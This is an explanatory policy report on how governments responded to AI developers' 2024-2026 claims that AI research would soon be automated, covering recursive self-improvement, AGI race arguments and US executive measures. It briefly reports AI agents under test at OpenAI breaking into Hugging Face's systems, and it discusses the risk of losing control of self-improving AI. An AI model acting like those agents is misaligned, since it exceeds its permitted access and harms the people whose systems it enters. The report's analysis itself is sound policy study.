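# How governments responded to AI developers' claims that AI research will soon be automated, 2024 to 2026

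## What the developers claimed and who in government had to answer

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development (writing code, running experiments, choosing which ideas to pursue) with little or no human labour. Computer scientists have speculated about it for decades. Between 2024 and 2026, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, moved from predicting human-level AI to naming dates by which AI systems would do AI research. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of some of these companies were asking governments to help slow the process. Legislators and officials had to decide how to respond to the companies' claims when the companies themselves held most of the evidence.

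### The terms

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do more of the building. Developers differ on how much human involvement the term allows. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserved it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and added that "we are not there yet". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) applied it to the whole process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. By OpenAI's definition, recursive self-improvement has been happening for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made that point to the Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, saying that researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the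 next. An official who hears that recursive self-improvement has begun therefore learns very little without also knowing how much human labour the process still requires.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper describes a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge a company's effective research workforce, that workforce produces better systems, and the better systems enlarge the workforce again.

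Automating AI research may not cause an explosion in progress, because good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues express the balance between a growing workforce and increasingly scarce ideas as a number, r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1 once AI does all the research, progress accelerates. At exactly 1 it continues at the same rate, and below 1 it slows. A company could therefore automate its research completely without causing an explosion. Chan and colleagues judged that productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed to cause one, though they thought newer systems were probably getting close.

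AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields. Neither has an agreed test. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling AGI a "hugely overloaded" term in October 2025 and saying that he would rather build an automated AI researcher and define what that meant. An automated AI researcher could come before AGI. Chan and colleagues think that AI may take over AI research before most other kinds of work, because AI research happens almost entirely on computers and often has clear measures of success.

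Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without a public release. AI systems that do AI research are used this way, so a law that applies only when a model goes on sale would not cover that use. Chan and colleagues reviewed the mandatory reporting rules in force and found that they either cover internal research use poorly or fail to specify what companies must report.

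### Writing the code and designing the successor

Anthropic reported that as of May 2026 its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its codebase. By Anthropic's account, Claude still had large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose, and a system that designs its own successor has to make that choice. Anthropic explained the distinction by describing how an engineer's job changes over a career. A new engineer gets a task that somebody else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced engineer gets only a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic said Claude could do the first two kinds of work.

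The development of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, fits the same description. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026), the researchers who worked on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, credited people with every idea they considered central. The models helped implement those ideas. Two months later, however, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

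The weaker claim, that AI could greatly speed up research while people still set its direction, still matters. Anthropic anticipated the objection that choosing problems is the part that counts, and replied that most progress in AI is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and Anthropic said Claude is good at this. The argument may well be right, but neither it nor the 80 percent figure shows that research could continue without people.

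### What they said, and when

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for public comment on a planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Google and many think tanks and trade bodies replied, as Just Security recorded. Anthropic (2025) sent its answer on March 6, with a date in it: powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". By powerful AI the company meant systems with the following abilities:

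- intellectual capabilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines
- use of every interface open to a person doing digital work
- autonomous reasoning through complex tasks over hours, days or even weeks
- control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections

Anthropic stated its forecast in three ways, with varying confidence, and an official could have quoted any of them accurately. In its letter to the White House, the company wrote that powerful AI "could emerge", based on current research trajectories. In the letter's introduction, it said without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", meaning by January 2029. In its public summary, it wrote that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, dropping the "could" and giving a narrower window.

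The summary listed six requests from Anthropic: government testing of models for national security risks, tighter controls on chip exports, better security at AI laboratories, 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027, faster adoption of AI in federal agencies, and better economic data. AI systems doing AI research was not one of the six subjects. After the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own proposals.

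On October 28, 2025, Altman and Pachocki announced in a livestream that OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports. These were targets for OpenAI's own engineering, whereas Anthropic had offered a forecast about AI in general. Both men qualified the targets. Altman called the intern date "plausible", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, and Pachocki warned against confusing the system with a human who researches AI.

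The 2028 system's intended capabilities were less settled than its date. The Decoder described Pachocki's target as a fully autonomous researcher that could run research projects independently. When OpenAI restated the aim in September 2026, it described an automated researcher working "under human supervision". Part of the difference may come from The Decoder's paraphrase. Still, anyone checking in March 2028 whether OpenAI has met its target will have to choose between the two descriptions.

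In March 2026 Elon Musk said that people were playing a shrinking part in improving the Grok models of his company xAI, and that full automation might come by the end of the year and no later than 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI had given a later date for a less demanding achievement. Other developers made weaker claims. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had written in 2025 of a "humanist superintelligence" that would operate within limits. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cautioned that self-improving systems had made their fast gains in settings such as games, where the outcome is easy to measure, and that the real world is "way messier". Shivam reported his remarks in *AI firms brace for self-improving autonomous systems* in May 2026.

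Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on June 4, 2026. The company wrote that if the trend in the length of tasks that models can complete held, AI systems could handle tasks that take a skilled person days within the year, and tasks that take weeks in 2027. It gave no date for full recursive self-improvement, which it called plausible but not inevitable, and warned that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Anthropic also described two other possible futures. It thought that a stall in progress was unlikely, and that the industry was probably heading toward a future in which AI does most of the development work while people still set the research directions and judge the results. The company wrote that it would expect to slow or pause its own work if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

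OpenAI published two texts on September 6, 2026. In one, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), it announced that it had built its research intern on schedule, "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company kept the March 2028 date for the researcher. OpenAI was more cautious in this post than in the October livestream. It wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and that rapid self-improvement was not necessarily something to pursue. It also said the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

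The other text was an essay by Pachocki (2026), *An Alien Mind*. Based on internal results that he did not publish there, he wrote of his "strong expectation that this speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". The word "could" qualifies the prediction, and he gave no date more specific than the next few years. Bloomberg made the prediction firmer in a report carried by Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026), which said that AI systems would soon improve themselves without human intervention.

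Pachocki directly asked governments for mandatory safety standards as a condition of further development, enforced by auditors, agencies or international bodies, and for international coordination to become a top priority. He said OpenAI was steering its research towards self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier, but denied that a great acceleration was the right choice for researchers collectively. He wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own where needed, but he believed the situation called for broader measures than one company could take.

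Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed on September 12 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and said that it was "starting to happen" across the industry. Three months earlier, Anthropic had used the term only for a fully autonomous system that did not yet exist. The two statements are compatible, since Amodei was describing a process that was only partly autonomous, but a reader who compared them and missed the change in meaning would conclude that Anthropic had built such a system over the summer.

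Amodei's other reason for alarm was a July 2026 incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. He proposed pacing, which means limiting the speed of frontier development without stopping it. Independent evaluators would work inside each developer with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate, with government support, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Altman and Musk endorsed the call within hours, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026).

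In a paper published the same month, Chan and colleagues wrote that AI was on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They cited "tentative extrapolations" in which AI systems could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. In its follow-up report in November, OpenAI described people as still central to AI development and said that readers should not take its reporting as a sign that it intended to pursue full self-improvement.

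### The bodies that had to answer

| Body | What it can do |
|---|---|
| US Congress | Passes federal law, including law that displaces state rules on the same matter (preemption). Its committees hold hearings and can compel testimony and documents. |
| The White House | Directs federal agencies, issues executive orders and negotiates with other governments. It needs Congress for most new legal duties on companies. |
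| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests AI models and writes technical guidance within the US Commerce Department. It relies largely on agreements that developers sign voluntarily. |
| US states | Pass their own AI laws where Congress has not preempted them, as California did in 2025 with a law on frontier developers, SB 53. |
| European Commission | Enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. |
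| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and publishes research from within the British government. It depends on developers for access. |
| International panels | Summarise the science for governments and bind nobody. The main ones are the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. |

CAISI is the former US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed in June 2025. Anthropic had asked the White House to preserve the institute that March. CAISI depends on cooperation, but the executive branch can also use compulsion. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, on unspecified national security grounds. Legislatures move more slowly, as the developers noticed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*,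 Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

### The positions they took

One response was to try to build the technology first. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. White House officials also wanted American dominance in AI, but doubted the warnings of catastrophe that accompanied the developers' forecasts. Some leaders largely took the developers' dates on trust. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year.

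Congressional committees questioned the companies and called witnesses. Supporters of disclosure, including OpenAI and Chan et al., wanted the law to require developers to report how far they had automated their research. Others wanted the law to limit self-improving AI directly, and Amodei (2026) joined them in November by proposing legal speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Many of these positions are compatible, and a legislator undecided about limits has good reason to ask for disclosure first. Bills that the sitting Congress does not pass will lapse when a new one convenes in January 2027.

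## The case for a national AGI program

Four months before Anthropic sent the White House its forecast, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. The twelve-member commission reports every year on how the economic relationship with China affects American security.

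### What the Commission asked for

The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different standards. A system that matched an ordinary, competent person at all mental work would meet only the first, and the second is close to what most writers call superintelligence. Officials running a programme with this goal would have trouble telling when they had reached it. The ambiguity also matters to the argument for a race, because the advantages that would justify one come mostly from systems that meet the second standard.

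The Commission wanted Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give items in the AI ecosystem a "DX rating". This is the highest rating in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules that let the US government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. A chipmaker would therefore have to fill the programme's orders before anyone else's. The Commission did not propose a budget or deadline, or say which agency should run the programme.

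Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the programme would have to run on contracts with AI companies. He described the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as contracts with industry too. On his account, the government would be awarding very large contracts to the companies already trying to build AGI.

Two other commissioners, Michael Wessel and Jacob Helberg, co-chaired the hearing on emerging technologies that informed the report's AI chapter, according to testimony published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Helberg was then also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the US military. All twelve members approved the report, but that vote covered 32 recommendations on subjects from parcel imports to biotechnology. The members voted separately on which ten mattered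 most, the chairman said at the launch (Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*). She discussed toxic toys, fentanyl and export controls but did not mention AGI. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that all twelve members felt strongly about the AGI proposal.

### From a short timeline to public money

The case for the programme rests on the belief that AGI is near. The Commission gave no date, and Kuiken said only that AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed". The following March, Anthropic forecast late 2026 or 2027. If that was roughly right, a government that waited for proof would have had one or two budget cycles to act.

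The next step in the argument is that the first country to have AGI gains an advantage its rivals cannot undo. The Commission wrote that a lead in technologies with first-mover advantages would tip the balance of power, but it was vague about how. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) were more specific in *Superintelligence Strategy*, although they doubt that any state could safely pursue such an advantage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that AI agents would turn capital into labour, so countries with more AI chips could outcompete others economically. They also argue that AI might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or produce a missile defence that could stop a retaliatory strike. Nuclear weapons would no longer deter a state with either capability, a position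 they call a "strategic monopoly".

Some developers had made similar arguments. In October 2024 Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*), though less than two years later he was asking the industry to slow down.

The feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe makes a lasting advantage more plausible. Without it, a lead of a few months would probably stay that size. With it, the lead could grow, because the leader's systems would be improving faster than the follower's.

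The commissioners also cited uncertainty about China's progress. Kuiken said Americans should assume they could be surprised at any time by how advanced China was, and should not rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair in 2025, was less worried about too little regulation than about being "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

These remarks rest on a comparison of two possible mistakes. The United States would waste some money if it ran the programme and China was not racing, but it may permanently lose its position if it holds back and China is. If so, even a modest chance that China is racing would justify a large expense, and the quality of the evidence about China would hardly matter. This is the most persuasive part of the case, but it works only if an unnecessary race does no harm beyond the wasted money.

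### The evidence that China was racing

The Commission set out its evidence in a chapter called *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Most of it concerns industrial policy:

- In July 2017 China's State Council issued a plan to make the country a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030.
- The Economist Intelligence Unit estimated that China's state-led investment in semiconductors had exceeded $150 billion since 2014.
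- In October 2023 Chinese government departments set a target of raising national computing power by about half by 2025.
- Huawei was building its own AI chips, and software to go with them, to replace those of the American company Nvidia.

This is good evidence that China wanted a strong AI industry that did not depend on American suppliers, but it does not show that the state had a programme to build AGI. Several of the Commission's own findings also make the situation look less urgent. The United States led in AI models, total computing power and, with its allies, advanced chips. Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing leading-edge logic chips, and the Commission thought China was unlikely to catch up at scale on high-end AI chips on its own with current technology.

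Critics who searched the full report of almost 800 pages found that it uses the term AGI only where the Commission recommends a race. They found no evidence in it for Helberg's claim, made to Reuters on the day of publication, that China was racing towards AGI. They compared his claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. The critics also noted technical errors, such as references to a "ChatGPT-3", which OpenAI never released, though these have little bearing on what China was doing.

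China could have had an AGI programme even though the public report cites none. The Commission receives classified briefings and puts some of what it learns in a classified annex, and a Chinese decision could have been both recent and secret. But Kuiken cited no secret finding and said that the country should act without waiting for one. A policy of assuming the worst about China regardless of the evidence is hard to argue against, because it would justify racing whether or not a report found a programme.

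Axios asked the commissioners whether recent advances by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had made them feel more urgency. Kuiken repeated his warning about surprise, and Schriver said the timing was helpful for an administration considering tighter export controls. DeepSeek's progress is evidence that a Chinese company could get close to the American frontier, so it is relevant to how long an American lead would last, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Beijing had decided to build AGI.

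### What an unnecessary race could cost

Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of the University of Oxford, dispute the assumption that a mistaken race only wastes money. They examine what else follows if advocates of a race are right that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive.

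One consequence is a risk of war. If American superintelligence would neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, China has a reason to stop the project first. Beijing might consider a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories safer than waiting. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without running this risk. Its rivals might not grasp the significance of superintelligence, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to. It might hide the project, which is unlikely given the energy and equipment involved. Or its rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. Spies could also undermine a partly secret project. They carried key information from the original Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, and if they can do the same with AI models,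 China will keep pace at a fraction of the cost.

Another risk is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but argue that the belief behind the race makes it both worse and more likely. It would be worse because the system could defeat any army. It would be more likely because, to give one country a decisive advantage, AI would have to improve too fast for others to catch up, perhaps because AI systems had taken over AI research. Researchers would then have very little time to develop new methods of control. When Axios asked Kuiken about this danger, he said there were "definitely risks along the way" and that he would rather the US government had this capability than the Chinese government, which does not address the concern that nobody would control it.

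Even if the United States kept its AGI under control, a race meant to protect democracy from authoritarian rule could weaken democracy at home. The few people in charge of the system would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China, and a project built quickly and in secret would give the public little say in how they used it.

A supporter of the programme could reply that the Commission asked for AGI and that these are dangers of superintelligence. The reply has some force, since Katzke and Futerman chose superintelligence as the clearest case of a decisive advantage. But while a race to build a weaker AGI would be less dangerous, there would also be much less reason to hurry. They point out that a country might gain more from spreading such a technology through its economy than from building it first, and that other states could probably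 keep up militarily.

### Whether the race is a trap

The two countries might be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think they are instead in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0.

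These numbers are only an illustration, but they show where the disagreement lies. Suppose a state thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to it, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so a state would need only a little trust in its rival. If the score for winning alone is 9 instead of 2, *p* has to be above one half. If it is more than 10, racing is always better and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Nobody can measure the real score, but advocates of a national programme are in effect claiming that it is very high. Katzke and Futerman set it low because the winner would first have to avoid a war, keep control of the system and preserve its own democracy.

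They also concede that a state acting alone might have good reason to race. In their example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, which would be as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds it. It would decide otherwise only if its estimate of the chance that China will build it fell below 10 percent.

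Katzke and Futerman rely on verification, which means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. They expect this to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would have few links to the rest of the economy. That assumption was questionable in 2024 and looks weaker now, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell models from the same families as the ones that speed up their research.

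Later papers develop both sides of the argument. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to explore why self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends the warning about war to Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips are made, and concludes that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

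### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree with the Commission that superintelligence is a matter of national security, and have no faith in voluntary pauses by companies. But they expect any state's open bid for a monopoly to fail because its rivals will sabotage the project. The sabotage could begin with covert operations that spoil training runs and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and say the AI powers are already in it.

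To keep this arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. They also want governments to keep AI chips away from terrorists and build more chip factories at home. A legislator who accepted these proposals would have many things to fund, but not a crash programme to reach AGI first. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that companies were already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects" of their own. The original Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US GDP, and the Commission never explained how much federal money its version would need on top of private spending.

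Hendrycks and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, expect a state that is falling behind to turn to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage will keep the peace, while Katzke and Futerman think sabotage could start a war. The nuclear precedent gives some reason to doubt that such attacks are inevitable. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They decided against it, and China had the bomb by 1964. Deterrence also requires each side to notice in time that the other is close to a breakthrough, which may be hard if the breakthrough comes from AI systems improving software in existing data centres. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the critics cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, has examined what would have to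 change for Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme to meet the conditions for deterrence.

### What Washington built instead

The Manhattan Project comparison reached federal policy a year after the Commission's report, but with a different goal. On November 24, 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), which called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order put the Department of Energy in charge of combining the government's supercomputers and scientific datasets into one AI platform to automate parts of scientific research. According to the department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the aim was to double the productivity and impact of American research.

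Like the Commission, the order says that America is in a race for dominance in AI. But the Genesis Mission is a plan to use AI to speed up science, while the Commission wanted a plan to acquire AGI. The comparison with the Manhattan Project also implies more funding than the order provided. Scientific American pointed out that the order set no defined budget and came while federal agencies were making deep cuts to research grants.

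The Commission had other priorities by then. In its next annual report, in November 2025, it urged Congress to fund a new quantum technology initiative and tighten the licensing of AI chip exports (Breaking Defense, 2025).

Congress responded to the prospect of AGI by creating a committee. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon. Section 1535 of the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on December 18, 2025, adopted the idea but renamed the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described its members as "top brass". According to Lawfare, they are to forecast how AI will develop, assess what adversaries are doing, write policies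 to reduce the risks and plan for advanced systems such as AGI. These tasks involve study and planning, not the contracts and procurement priority that the Commission had requested.

According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, the defence secretary had until April 1, 2026 to set up the committee, which must meet every quarter. A Congressional Research Service (2026) summary from that month says only that the act directs the secretary to create the committee, not whether he had met the deadline or whether the committee had met. The committee's report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.

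## How the US executive paired AI dominance with doubts about catastrophic risk

In October 2024, a month before the Commission recommended a race to AGI, President Joe Biden told the government's AI testers to find out whether AI models could build other dangerous models. The instruction is one clause in the long text of AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). Biden gave the AI Safety Institute, the body that later became CAISI, 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models for their ability to:

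- aid offensive cyber operations
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously
- "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities"

In the last item, "such capabilities" means the dangerous ones earlier in the list. Testers therefore had to find out whether a model could produce another model that was good at cyberattacks, for example. They did not have to measure how much of a company's research AI was doing, or whether that research was speeding up. The tests were voluntary, so a company could decline them. They were to take place before a model's public release, and the memorandum did not clearly cover a model that a company kept for its own researchers.

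Biden left office 88 days into the 180-day period. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the memorandum.

Biden also wanted American dominance in AI. His memorandum made it policy that the United States "must lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" and warned about losing ground to competitors. It treated safety testing as one way to keep the country ahead, while Trump's officials mostly described safety rules as a burden that could put it behind.

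### Opportunity instead of safety

Vice President JD Vance set out the new position on February 11, 2025, at a summit of governments and AI companies in Paris. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He said the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories. His best-known line, reported by The Washington Times (2025), was that it would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

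Vance argued on economic grounds that AI was a young industry that could do a great deal of good, and that excessive regulation could kill it first. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, a sympathetic opinion piece (Hodges, 2025), quotes his caveat that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". But he gave no test for telling a reasonable concern from hand-wringing, and a legislator would need one to decide what to do about automated AI research. More than 60 countries signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025).

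The White House turned this outlook into a programme with the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Its title began "Winning the Race", and most of its recommendations were about removing rules, building data centres and exporting American technology. It also acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier models are poorly understood. It recommended research on controlling AI systems and recommended that CAISI evaluate models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and new weapons. The plan gave instructions to federal agencies but put no duties on AI companies. None of its recommendations would have required a developer to tell the government how far it had automated its research.

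Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, applied the same thinking abroad when he told the United Nations Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. His objection was to who would make the rules, so someone who believed AI was extremely dangerous could share it. It ruled out the kind of international authority that Pachocki would suggest a year later, but not direct talks between governments, such as the dialogue on AI that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026.

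David Sacks, a technology investor whom Trump appointed as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went further than Vance. In January 2026 he called the fear that unconstrained AI would harm humanity a "self-inflicted injury" for the United States, according to Fortune (2026). He thought pessimism could make the country lose the AI race. That claim depends on the fear being mistaken, and the previous summer Sacks had argued that it was.

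### Sacks's argument against a runaway leader

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and many people had expected more from it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks gave a fuller argument on August 9, in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces. It can be set out like this:

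1. People who predicted catastrophe expected a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors far behind and quickly become a superintelligence.
2. If a rapid take-off were happening, the leader would be pulling away from everyone else.
3. The leading models instead score about the same on benchmarks.
4. Companies keep overtaking one another with each new release.
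5. Models are specialising in areas such as coding, mathematics or personality, and no single model is best at everything.
6. Therefore a rapid take-off is not happening, and the predictions of catastrophe were wrong.

Sacks added that five American companies were competing hard at the frontier, which he thought was good for the country and kept power from concentrating. Fortune (2025) listed this competition first among his reasons for optimism. But he wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", as quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He seems to have repeated on the podcast he co-hosts that the industry was not in a loop of recursive self-improvement, according to All-In Predictions (2025), an unofficial log of the show.

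The third premise has held up well. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of AI capability and scored three points lower on another, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. Mowshowitz is far more worried about AI than Sacks is, so he had no reason to exaggerate the similarity. More than a year after Sacks wrote, no company had pulled away from the rest. The fourth premise also looks sound, since companies this close can easily change places.

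The fifth always supported Sacks's case less, because a model can speed up AI research without being the best at everything. It mainly has to be good at writing code and running experiments, and coding is one of the specialities he listed.

Evidence from 2026 has weakened the second premise most. On November 5 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, released a study of Anthropic based on extensive access to the company. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that researchers estimated greater use of AI in research and development could account for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If that is even roughly right, AI was already speeding up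 AI development at a company that had not pulled far ahead of its main competitor.

This is possible because the gap between companies doesn't show how fast they are moving. Suppose two companies each gain 15 points a year on some measure of capability, and the second is a month behind the first, so the gap is a little over one point. If AI doubles the pace at both, the gap grows to two and a half points, which would still look like a close race. Sacks's test would detect one company accelerating alone for a long time, but probably not several accelerating together.

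The METR study is not conclusive, partly because it covered only one company. *Iron Makes Iron* also reports two objections from researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who were speaking for themselves. The first is that Anthropic had removed so much data from the public version that outsiders could not check it properly. The second is that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. More computing power could therefore explain some of the progress without any feedback loop.

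Sacks, too, was relying on publicly available models, and companies do not release everything they build. Krishnan's critics noted at the time that OpenAI had given the name GPT-5 to a fast, cheap model when it had another, unreleased model that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A disappointing product is therefore weak evidence of what researchers inside the company are using.

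Sacks had, and still has, good grounds for saying that no single company was pulling far ahead, but his conclusion was broader than his evidence. By 2026 most developers were making a different claim, that AI would soon do much or all of AI research, which could happen even if no company pulled far ahead. Close competition may even make automation more likely. Pachocki justified OpenAI's pursuit of self-improvement by the need to stay at the frontier, as one would expect from a company with close rivals.

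Dean Ball, who helped draft the Action Plan at the White House and later joined OpenAI, took a more careful sceptical view. Writing in a personal capacity in *Iron Makes Iron*, he separates "weak recursion", in which a technology is an important input to making more of itself, from "strong recursion". He thinks companies have long used AI to improve AI and that governments would do harm by treating this as a danger in itself. But he calls it a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, and he supports laws to prevent it. He shares Sacks's worry about overregulation but doesn't rely on the claim that self-improvement is not happening. His approach would require someone to know how much control people still have over AI development inside each company.

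### What changed in 2026

The administration's actions in 2026 were more cautious than its earlier statements, although officials kept most of the old language. The main measures differed a good deal in what they required.

| Measure | What it requires | Does it bind companies? | Does it reach automated research inside companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2 | Government testing of frontier models before release | No. Companies choose whether to take part. | Not if a company never plans to release the model. |
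| Suspension of foreign access, June | Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Yes, but only Anthropic | Only indirectly, by limiting who could use the models. |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 29 | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | No | In part. The controls apply during training, but the text does not name automated research. |
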